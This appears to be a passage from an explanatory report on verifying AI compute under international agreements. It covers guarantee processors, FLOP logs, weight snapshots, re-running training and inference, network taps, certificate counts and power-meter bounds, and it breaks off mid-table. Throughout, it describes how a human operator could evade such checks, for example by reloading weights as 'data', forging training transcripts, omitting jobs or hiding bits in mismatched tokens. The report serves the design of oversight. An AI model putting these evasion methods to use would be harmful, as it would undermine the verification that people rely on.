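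Repetition could make the log much smaller. If a training run repeats the same sequence every 10 seconds, the guarantee processor can store the sequence once and add 1 kilobyte per repetition to record anything that changed. The combined log for 100,000 chips would then grow by only 10 megabytes per second, plus the stored sequences. But the saving shrinks for jobs whose sequence depends on the data, which are also the jobs for which a static declaration doesn't work.

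### Frameworks that expose only checkable functions

A verifier could require all work to go through a restricted framework that offers only functions the guarantee processor can check. For example, if the framework doesn't support loops whose length depends on the data, every job has a fixed sequence of operations that the developer can declare in advance. The framework could also require the developer to enter the number of layers and parameters, which would make a limit on model size easy to check.

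This avoids much of the uncertainty in analysing arbitrary code. An honest developer is less likely to fail a test because of an unusual program, since the framework wouldn't accept the program. However, researchers can't use a new method until somebody adds it to the framework. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch instead of building a new framework, but acknowledge that code written without security in mind may contain exploitable flaws.

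A framework normally runs on the host, so the operator could modify or bypass it. The restriction holds only if the accelerator rejects work from any source other than the framework. An interlock could enforce this by accepting only commands signed by an attested copy of the framework, but then the TCB includes the framework and the CPU's TEE as well as the guarantee processor. If the guarantee processor checks every operation itself, it won't accept a false declaration from a framework on the host, but these checks are harder to build.

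For developers who refuse both a restricted framework and a detailed declaration, Petrie and Aarne consider automatic scanning, in which the guarantee processor looks for signs of forbidden work in kernels, memory use, network traffic and power. The processor could even use a language model that runs inside the secured hardware, to assure the developer that no details leave it. An open adversary could keep changing a forbidden job until the scanner accepted it, but a covert adversary would risk being caught later, because an improved scanner might find the job in old logs.

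### Counting FLOP across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne develop one check in detail, a count of all the FLOP that could have contributed to a model. A chip can't simply send its running total along with its results, because results often return to a chip that has already helped to produce them.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back.

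| Event | Single running total | Log with a separate entry for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work and sends the result | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B finishes its work and returns the result | 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A adds what it has received to its own total | 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| Final count | 5,000 | 3,000 |

The single total counts A's work twice. With separate entries, A can see that the 2,000 FLOP in B's log are its own. When chip *i* receives data from chip *j*, its interlock updates the entry for every source *s* by keeping the higher value:

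*L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) ← max( *L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*), *L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*) )

The total is the sum of the entries. At the start of a job, each accelerator switches off long enough to lose its stored data, and its interlock creates a new session identity with a count of zero. The interlock then puts its log at the front of everything the chip sends. When a result leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed copy of the log, so someone who later combines two results can avoid counting their shared work twice.

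The count tends to be too high. The interlock can't identify which work influenced the result, so it includes everything a chip has done since it was last switched off, even unrelated jobs. But the count may also miss some relevant work, such as failed attempts to generate training examples that the chip never sent on.

Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The log would add only 3% to a 1-gigabyte transfer, but it would make a 1-megabyte message about 30 times as large. Large clusters might therefore have to send only the entries that have changed, or let some devices summarise the counts for a group.

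When a chip streams a result, it may keep computing after it has sent the log and the first part of the result. The interlock can add an allowance for this extra work and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds it. The allowance doesn't accumulate as data moves around the cluster, because each receiver keeps the highest value for each source instead of adding the values together.

### Data from outside the cluster

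A developer could try to reset the compute count by declaring trained weights as new data. Suppose a rule limits each model to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The developer could stop its run at the limit, save the weights, restart the chips and load the weights as "training data", which would start a new log at zero.

Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. In the first, the interlock records the hash and size of all incoming data from outside, and an auditor later confirms having inspected data with the same hash. The auditor might check a random sample to see whether people wrote the text. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter without an explanation, but the interlock would keep a total so that they couldn't add up to a whole model.

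The second defence is to delay outside data. The interlock accepts it only with proof, perhaps from an auditor or a public blockchain, that its hash existed at least three months earlier. To reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the company would need ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, or 27 months plus the time for the runs. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and give 30 months.) Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough against chips secretly working in parallel, because such chips have to exchange results constantly.

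An honest developer also has to reload saved weights after a hardware failure. If the weights carry their signed log, the developer could do this without delay, because the count would resume where it stopped. Text written by another AI model is harder to handle. A small file of worked solutions may have taken a great deal of computing to produce, and its hash doesn't show how much. Petrie and colleagues list compute hidden in training data as an open problem, though they expect it to be solvable.

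### The total depends on each local count

The scheme assumes every interlock has an accurate count of the FLOP its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, the kernel code or an estimate based on power use. Signatures and encryption protect the count as it travels between chips, but they can't correct a count that was false before it was sent.

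Suppose a company uses 50,000 chips for a run of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so each chip performs 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. If one chip's counter shows zero, the total barely changes. If a flaw makes every counter register only 60% of the work, the signed total is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. The operator would therefore gain far more from finding a flaw that all the chips share than from tampering with a few of them.

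The verifier's remaining reliance on the host therefore depends on the source of the local count. If the interlock gets the count from the driver, the total is as easy to falsify as an ordinary utilisation report. A count based on the kernel code is reliable only if the interlock sees every kernel. The guarantee processor could avoid both problems by assuming that the accelerator worked at its maximum rate whenever it was on, which requires only a clock and a reliable sign that the chip has power. Each H100 in the example would take about 87 days at 40% of its maximum rate, so this assumption would give a total of about 3.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 2.5 times the true figure. The verifier could use that total to catch gross underreporting but not to enforce a precise limit.

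### From a funding round to working hardware

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a funding round for projects to show that the concept is feasible. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the investor Blake Borgeson provided the money. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, covered the wider field.

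In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that measures power at high resolution. Such a device can cross-check other evidence, but it doesn't test a compute graph. According to Davidad, the original plan was to demonstrate the separate processor alongside a current NVIDIA chip, and future chips could include it on the same piece of silicon.

A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas cited FlexHEG as a case where existing physical protections may fail, because an adversary with enough time can extract a chip's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, from April 2026, specifies an architecture and estimates the cost of a demonstration device. The work so far consists of designs, funding and one measuring device, and doesn't yet show that a guarantee processor can check a real training run.

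Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could build a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting integration. If integration proved straightforward, deployment could follow in two to four years, which from April 2025 means between 2027 and 2029. Their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 therefore required nearly everything to go well.

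### Who pays, who repairs and who controls updates?

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2%, rising to 5% if a regulation required it and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. For a $4 billion cluster, that would be $40–80 million, $200 million and $800 million. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that the hardware also has benefits, because it could let countries export chips widely while keeping guarantees about their use. A developer that already has all the chips it needs would gain less from this.

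Bandwidth is a greater obstacle than the price of the guarantee processor. Fast network cards handle 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second, which is one ninth of an H100's NVLink rate. Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding method in which the devices authenticate only a random selection of data blocks. If they check one block in 100, they will probably miss a single altered block but detect tampering with hundreds. This method leaves the data unencrypted, and the devices would still have to authenticate every critical message, such as FLOP logs.

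Repairs are difficult if nobody may open the enclosure. If every interruption in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had required opening an enclosure, a 72-chip enclosure would have needed opening about twice during the run. At that rate, a single-chip enclosure would need opening about once in five years. The true rate would be lower, since not every interruption requires a physical repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, so that an enclosure can stay closed after a few have failed. This is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

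Whoever controls the guarantee processor's software updates can change what it checks. An agreement could require signatures from a set number of parties, such as three out of five states, before a device accepts new software. It might require more signatures for a complete replacement than for a small change to a limit. This would prevent one state from changing the rules alone, but the owner of the chips may object to a change that three other states support.

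For verification, updates can be voluntary, because each signed claim identifies the rules that the device checked. An owner that refuses an update keeps its chips working but can't prove compliance with the new rules. Enforcement needs a stronger measure, such as an operating licence that expires unless the device has a recent version. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Davidad would allow updates about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. His design would deliver them over a link that carries data only inward, and would require governments to disclose every rule that can stop a computation.

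Davidad also wants a permanent guarantee that no future update can turn the devices into tools for secret surveillance. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could provide this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then enforce the definition with firmware that nobody could change, even to fix a mistake. The manufacturer also couldn't fix a flaw in a basic set of irrevocable permissions without the owners' cooperation. Petrie and colleagues therefore think the best way to protect owners is to use the devices for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners choose to make, and to leave out any mechanism for forcing updates.

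## Can declared work be checked by running it again?

A guarantee processor has to check work as it happens, before the accelerator overwrites the inputs. A verifier could instead wait and run some of the work again on other hardware. An untrusted host can keep the records for this, as long as it can't change them later. The prover first commits to its records by handing over their hashes. The verifier then picks records at random, and the prover must produce contents that match the hashes. Hardware that both sides accept then repeats the recorded work and compares the results. The prover has to commit before the verifier chooses, because a prover that knew the choices in advance could keep honest records of only that work.

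### Weight snapshots hashed by the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies this idea to large training runs. A large model's weights don't fit in one accelerator's memory, so each chip holds a portion, called a shard, whose values change with every training step. At random moments, firmware on the chip would pause the work, hash the shard and send a full copy to the host. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two unrelated runs would practically never produce the same shard.

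| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the moment of the snapshot | Chip | A prover that knew the moment could swap in other weights |
| Read the memory and hash the shard | Chip | The host could hash something else |
| Keep the hash | Chip, or a server the verifier trusts | The host could delete it |
| Store the full copy of the shard | Host | Any change would break the match with the hash |
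| Store the training data, settings and intermediate weights | Host | The same, once the prover has handed over their hashes |

If a server keeps the hashes, the chip signs each one and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. If the host blocks the message, its own training run stops.

The chip must also reject firmware that lacks the logging function, so the chip's manufacturer and security hardware stay in the trusted computing base (TCB). Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat these protections. Inspectors would therefore examine randomly chosen chips for damage and confirm that the owner still has them.

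Suppose a rule limits training runs to about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An owner of 100,000 H100s secretly continues a run to twice the limit, doing the extra training on 314 of the chips over a year. If each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days, Shavit's formula requires 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough for 10 million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

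The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. It has no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or modelling the climate. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from taking snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agreed to monitor.

### Repeating a few segments of the training

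A snapshot doesn't reveal which data and settings produced it. The prover therefore has to supply a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit turns to proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers prove they had trained a model.

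The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, *W*<sub>*i*</sub> and *W*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>, which are *k* training steps apart. Starting from the first, it trains on the recorded data for *k* steps and gets its own version of the second, *W*′<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>. It accepts the segment if

‖ *W*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub> − *W*′<sub>*i*+*k*</sub> ‖ < ε

The bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is an allowance for rounding differences. If a run has 10,000 segments, repeating 100 of them takes 1% of the original compute.

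Jia and colleagues considered a forger who has the finished model and the dataset but doesn't know the order of the data. Even so, other researchers later forged transcripts that passed the original test. A prover under a treaty also knows the true transcript, and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the training. Shavit calls this harder problem proof-of-training-transcript and leaves a provably secure solution to future work.

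One partial defence is for the prover to commit to its data and settings before training starts, with the chip logging the hash. The prover then can't write a false transcript to fit a snapshot, because it has to commit before it knows what the snapshot will contain. This defence doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run.

### Constraints on false transcripts

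Baker and colleagues say a transcript must be both faithful, meaning that running the declared work gives the declared result, and unique, meaning that nobody could practically have produced it without doing that work. Re-running segments tests only faithfulness. To test uniqueness, they collect constraints that an honest transcript should satisfy and a forged one probably wouldn't. Several come from proof-of-training-data, a 2023 proposal by Choi and colleagues.

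| Constraint | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| The starting weights are verifiably random | Presenting a model that is already trained as the start of a new run |
| The order of the data is verifiably random | Forgeries that need a carefully arranged sequence |
| The model remembers the most recent data best | Adding data to the transcript or leaving data out |
| The weights change without sudden jumps | Joining pieces of different runs |
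| Checkpoints improve about as fast as similar training runs suggest | Inserting checkpoints that training didn't produce |
| The code has the structure of ordinary training | Copying in finished weights |
| The transcript reproduces values that a chip or network tap logged | Describing a run that never took place on those chips |

A transcript that joins pieces of different runs is hard to catch by sampling, because every segment is genuine except the one containing the join. If the transcript has 10,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 300, it has a 3% chance of picking that one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend applying tests that need little compute, such as the one for sudden jumps, to every segment.

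The constraint on code addresses a program that looks like training but loads weights prepared elsewhere. In ordinary training, each step has the form

*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the gradient, which describes how the model's error changes with each weight, and *u* turns the gradients so far into an update. The verifier can require the prover to supply these parts as separate functions and run each in isolation. It can replace the gradient calculation with its own and limit *u* to a short program. A prover that wanted to smuggle in finished weights would then have to hide them in the function that measures the error, which the verifier could examine more closely. Developers might have to maintain a second version of their code for these checks.

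Baker and colleagues don't know which constraints would be enough, and researchers have run only limited experiments on them. A random data order also conflicts with reinforcement learning and with training that moves from easy to hard examples. Shavit points out that the verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. The verifier can therefore keep some tests secret.

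### Why the second run can give a different answer

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but their results can also depend on the order of addition, which can vary because they split long sums among many threads.

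*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that submitted one prompt 1,000 times to the same model, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers. A verifier that required identical results would therefore accuse honest operators.

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and propose a remedy for each. For example, the prover can record its random seeds. In some mixture-of-experts models, a request's path through the network depends on the other requests in the batch, so the verifier must repeat the whole batch. They suggest using whole-number arithmetic throughout to avoid the rounding problem.

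Cankaya's experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggest that such a drastic remedy is usually unnecessary. Two common software packages gave identical results without modification, as long as the hardware, software settings and batch size stayed the same. Different cards of the same GPU model also gave identical results. The exceptions were some AI models with weights compressed to whole numbers, where the software still added floating-point results in whatever order the threads finished.

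Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU, and tested it on a language model with 4 billion parameters. A verifier could use such a program to check exact results without owning the same GPUs, though Cankaya hasn't yet optimised it for speed.

Exact repetition could in principle expose an operator that adds an undeclared request to a batch, because a larger batch usually changes the rounding. But Cankaya found that when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size no longer affected the results, so an extra request would not be detectable from them. When the model was generating its answer, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, also gave identical results.

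These experiments cover inference only. Shavit expected two repetitions of the same training run to diverge gradually because of small hardware variations. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. For now, a verifier that re-runs training segments still needs the allowance ε.

### Error rates for re-checking inference

Karvonen and colleagues accept that results will differ slightly and test whether the differences are too large. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which often processes tokens three to five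 times as fast as writing the answer did. For each token, it calculates

δ = (ℓ<sub>*v*</sub> + *T g*<sub>*v*</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>*p*</sub> + *T g*<sub>*p*</sub>)

ℓ is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The subscript *v* marks the token the verifier would have picked, and *p* marks the provider's. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold.

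More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. A second method, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, reached the same AUC with two tokens. However, fingerprints show only that the text and the internal values are consistent with each other, so a provider could write any text and compute valid fingerprints for it.

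Smaller changes were harder to detect. With one 30-billion-parameter model, the test was poor at detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when honest providers might be using either of two GPU models, because ordinary differences between the GPUs hid much of the change.

The rates of false alarms and missed violations both depend on the threshold, so an AUC doesn't give either one. An AUC of 0.999 guarantees only that the product of the two rates is at most 0.001. If 1% of honest samples cause false alarms, the test might still miss up to 10% of violations. Karvonen and colleagues' charts use a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would suit a customer who occasionally checks a supplier. At that rate, a treaty verifier making a million checks a day would get 10,000 false alarms, so it would need a stricter threshold and more tokens per check.

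An operator could also hide messages in the mismatching tokens. If each of the 2% of tokens that might differ even when the operator is honest could hide one bit, a billion tokens would carry 2.5 megabytes of hidden data. Cankaya prefers exact repetition for this reason.

### Network taps and a sealed test environment

Shavit's scheme depends on the chip to produce honest hashes. Cankaya, in the MIRI draft, would produce them outside the chip, from traffic on the cables:

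1. The prover groups its accelerators into pods, each with perhaps a few hundred chips. A pod may communicate with the outside only over links that carry a network tap.
2. The tap copies the traffic and hashes it in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents. Its logic is fixed in hardware, so there is no software to attack.
3. The verifier receives the hashes. The prover keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest that says, for example, which hashes cover the answer to a particular request.
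4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover loads the matching traffic, along with details such as the batch size, into a test environment inside its own facility that has no ordinary network connection.
5. At least three computers in this environment, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, reassemble the files, repeat the work and check whether the rules allow it. They release a result only if they agree.

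The two sides never have to trust the same chip in this system. Both must inspect only the simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that copy a signal and links that carry light in only one direction. The three computers must come from different suppliers, since a flaw they all shared would defeat the comparison.

A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to run a large model, so each party's machine passes the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU. The machine gives the GPU the inputs but not the output the prover declared, so a sabotaged GPU can't return the expected answer without doing the calculation.

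The host can run any software under this design. If it writes a false label in the manifest, the label won't match the reassembled file, and if it loses the plaintext, the prover fails the check. Security depends instead on guards, inspections and having no other routes out of the pod, such as radio signals or signals sent through the power lines. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be held below kilobits per second, but not eliminated. At 1,000 bits per second, a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would take about 206 years to leak out. But ordinary text could leak at about 125 characters per second, which might be enough for someone secretly using a forbidden model.

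Training is harder to monitor this way. A run on thousands of chips would need a pod as large as the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links between servers. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording everything on one such link could fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the taps would have to record random samples. Confidential mode would also encrypt much of this traffic, so the prover would have to release the keys inside its facility, if the hardware allows that, or turn confidential mode off.

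Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps. Cankaya hopes to install the system in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware. But nobody has built the whole system, and the draft leaves open how to install and power the equipment securely.

Keeping the plaintext costs little. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds roughly 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Privacy is a more serious objection, because some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored. The verifier could pick from the hashes straight away, and the prover could then keep only the chosen records, but the verifier couldn't apply a better test to the rest later.

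Cankaya tentatively suggests zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to the sealed environment. These let a prover show mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. They are slow to produce, and one system Cankaya cites takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving only a sample of requests makes the workload more manageable. By Cankaya's calculation, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding.

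### Records from the chip or from the cables?

Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to building accelerators or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Sabotage is hard to rule out, and new chips take years to develop, whereas taps could work with the chips data centres already have.

Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could give the clearest view and expect them eventually to leave the smallest margin of error. Firmware on the chip can record which GPU kernels ran and what was in memory, while a tap at the edge of a pod records only what crosses the edge. If a company trained a forbidden model inside the pod and left the weights there for six months, the tap would have nothing to record until the weights moved. A chip that took Shavit's snapshots would have logged the run as it happened.

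The two positions differ mainly in what they assume about the prover. A domestic regulator that accepts NVIDIA's certificates would learn more from the chip. Between rival states, the prover might have sabotaged the chip, but the chip's hash could still give the re-run an additional value to reproduce. Baker and colleagues propose using chips and taps as separate layers, so that a prover would have to defeat both.

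### What can 300 random checks establish?

The formula for finding wrong entries in a matrix also applies to records. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. That probability is almost the same for a million records as for a billion.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
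|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

One per cent of a large fleet is still a lot of compute. In a fleet of 200,000 H100s, it is the work of 2,000 chips, which could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year at 40% of their maximum rate. Repeating the audit reduces how much false work a prover can hide. If the verifier makes 300 checks every day, a prover that wants a 50% chance of going undetected for a year must keep the false share to about 0.0006%, or roughly the work of one chip.

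These figures hold only if a false record always fails the check. If the re-run catches only half of the false records it examines, 300 checks will catch at least one 78% of the time instead of 95%. If the prover has found a forgery that always passes, more checks don't help. The verifier must also pick the records at random, after the prover has committed to them.

The formula counts records regardless of their size. If one record in a million covers an entire forbidden training run, 300 checks will find it 0.03% of the time. Each record has to be small, such as a single pass through a model or a few training steps, so that a large violation spans many of them. The verifier also won't find a job that no chip or tap recorded, however many checks it makes.

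## How would work left out of the declaration be found?

Re-running sampled records can't reveal a job that nobody recorded. Suppose a company runs 5,000 jobs in a month and gives the verifier 4,990 certificates. Every certificate is genuine, and the verifier could re-run all 4,990 jobs without finding a discrepancy. The other ten jobs may have been failed tests or parts of a forbidden training run, and the certificates would be equally valid either way.

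Completeness is therefore the hardest property to trust the host with. A false description of a job has to fit hashes, weights and results that the verifier can check, but if the host leaves the job out, the verifier has nothing to check. Leaving a job out also takes little skill, because the host starts the jobs, stores the certificates and sends them on. The verifier needs some evidence of the total amount of work, in a form that the host can't reduce.

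### What must the chip do itself?

Baker and colleagues propose four remedies for missing certificates, and a verifier could combine them. All four assume that secure boot keeps the approved system software running on every accelerator and CPU.

One remedy is for each chip to count the certificates it prepares. The chip adds one to the count when it starts preparing a certificate, so the host can't avoid the count by interrupting a job just before it ends. The chip stores the count in a form that can only increase, for example by burning tiny fuses. On request, it signs the count together with the verifier's nonce, and the verifier compares the count with the number of certificates it has received. The host can refuse to pass on the signed count, but it can't lower it. The count doesn't show whether a missing certificate covered a one-minute test or three weeks of training.

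A chip without permanent protected storage could keep its certificates in working memory, as long as it never lost power. It would have to protect that memory from the host and prove that it had stayed on. To prove this, the system software could log the time since start-up, or hold a password that the verifier sent encrypted when the chip started. A restart would erase both the password and the certificates. The verifier would then know that records might be missing, but not what they contained, and the operator could blame the restart on a hardware fault.

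With compute accounting, the system software records in each certificate how much computing the job used, for instance in GPU-hours. The verifier compares the total with what the hardware could have delivered. The more work is left out, the larger the gap. The chip needs a reliable clock but no permanent storage. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must be able to detect or counter overclocking, which makes a chip do more work per hour than its specifications allow. The verifier also has to learn from another source how many chips there are and how long they were on.

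The remaining remedy is to renew a chip's offline licence only after its certificates have arrived. The chip must check the signature on each renewal, keep track of time and restrict itself when the licence lapses. A host could still forward nine certificates and withhold the tenth, so each renewal would have to match the chip's own count of certificates.

Licensing could let the verifier shut down the prover's chips, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few designated chips belonging to the prover could approve the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would then know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. If the prover feared sabotage of the designated chips, it could keep spares in a highly secure place.

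Licensing also has the advantage that a chip in a hidden building outside the declared cluster would need a licence too. The other remedies work only on chips the verifier knows about.

All four replace trust in the host with trust in the chip's hardware and system software, which may not be safe yet. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

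### An account for 1,000 chips

Suppose a company declares 1,000 NVIDIA A100s. Over 30 days, they provide 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours. The company's certificates account for 600,000 of these, which leaves 120,000 unaccounted for. That is equivalent to about 167 chips working all month without a certificate.

To convert the gap to FLOP, the verifier needs the chip's speed and its utilisation, meaning the share of that speed the work achieved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives the A100's peak as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly achieves about 50% of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, the gap amounts to

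120,000 × 3,600 × (312 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.5 ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this would be enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. H100s are about three times as fast, so the same gap would be about 2.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The company will probably reply that the chips were idle, and some of them surely were. Chips wait for repairs, data and customers. If the company can prove that 72,000 of the missing chip-hours were idle, only 48,000 remain unexplained.

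A prover can also make the gap too small by declaring more computing than it did, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice. If a tenth of the certified chip-hours were invented, the chips would have had another 60,000 hours for other work. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicate jobs and useless calculations in the code, and would require the prover to supply intermediate results that the verifier can reproduce. They expect the useless calculations to be the hardest to detect.

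An efficient operator can create the same problem without inventing any jobs. If the verifier can confirm the declared operations but not the hours, it has to calculate the hours:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the certificates add up to 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that work would take 600,000 chip-hours. If the company's software achieved 50%, the work took only 480,000, and the gap is twice as large as it looked.

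| Assumption | Unexplained chip-hours | FLOP at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The certificates are accurate and no idle time is proven | 120,000 | 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The company proves 72,000 idle chip-hours | 48,000 | 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| A tenth of the certified chip-hours were invented | 180,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| The declared work needed only 480,000 chip-hours | 240,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

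If the verifier protected itself by always assuming 50% utilisation, an honest company whose software achieves 40% would be unable to explain 120,000 chip-hours of real work. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice and, if necessary, help the prover reach it. Some error would remain, since even within Meta's Llama 3 run, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

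An error of this size matters more in a larger cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an unexplained sixth of capacity would be about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a month. Baker and colleagues expect external monitoring to be useful mainly in the early years of an agreement, because a given AI capability requires less compute over time, so a fixed margin of error hides more capability.

The account also covers only declared chips. Baker and colleagues propose finding hidden ones by checking the location and ownership of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with cameras and identity marks that are hard to copy. Chips sold before the checks began would be harder to trace.

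Employees might also report a hidden cluster. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and a data centre also needs builders and suppliers. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work against a small, closely watched group.

### How much hidden work can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, and an external meter can measure it without going through the host. In October 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examined how tightly such a reading bounds the work a chip could have done.

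Undeclared work is difficult to detect from energy use because some operations use more energy than others. On an A100, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values being multiplied. A verifier who doesn't want to accuse honest operators must allow for the high end of the range. If the declared work used less energy than that, the operator could have used the difference to power undeclared work.

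The paper expresses the hidden work as β, a share of the operations the chip could have done at full speed in the declared number format. If the declared work used a share *h* of that capacity, then

β(*h*) = min[ *h*(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>)/*r*<sub>cov</sub> + Δ*P*/(*r*<sub>cov</sub>*F*), (1 − *h*)γ ]

The expression before the comma is the limit set by energy. Here *r*<sub>hi</sub> and *r*<sub>lo</sub> are the highest and lowest energy per operation for declared work, *r*<sub>cov</sub> is the lowest for hidden work, Δ*P* is the uncertainty in the chip's background power, and *F* is its peak speed. The expression after the comma is the limit set by time, because hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor γ accounts for hidden work that uses a faster number format.

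With the measured values (*r*<sub>cov</sub> = 0.51 picojoules, Δ*P* = 41.2 watts and γ = 2), the worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. β is then 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. Hidden work can exceed that capacity because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The bound is pessimistic because it combines extremes that may never occur together. The researchers therefore also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one fully declared and one containing hidden work. The most work they hid this way was 41% of capacity, so the true worst case for this GPU lies between 41% and 116%.

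Extra information would reduce the bound considerably:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added row by row | Largest hidden share (β) |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
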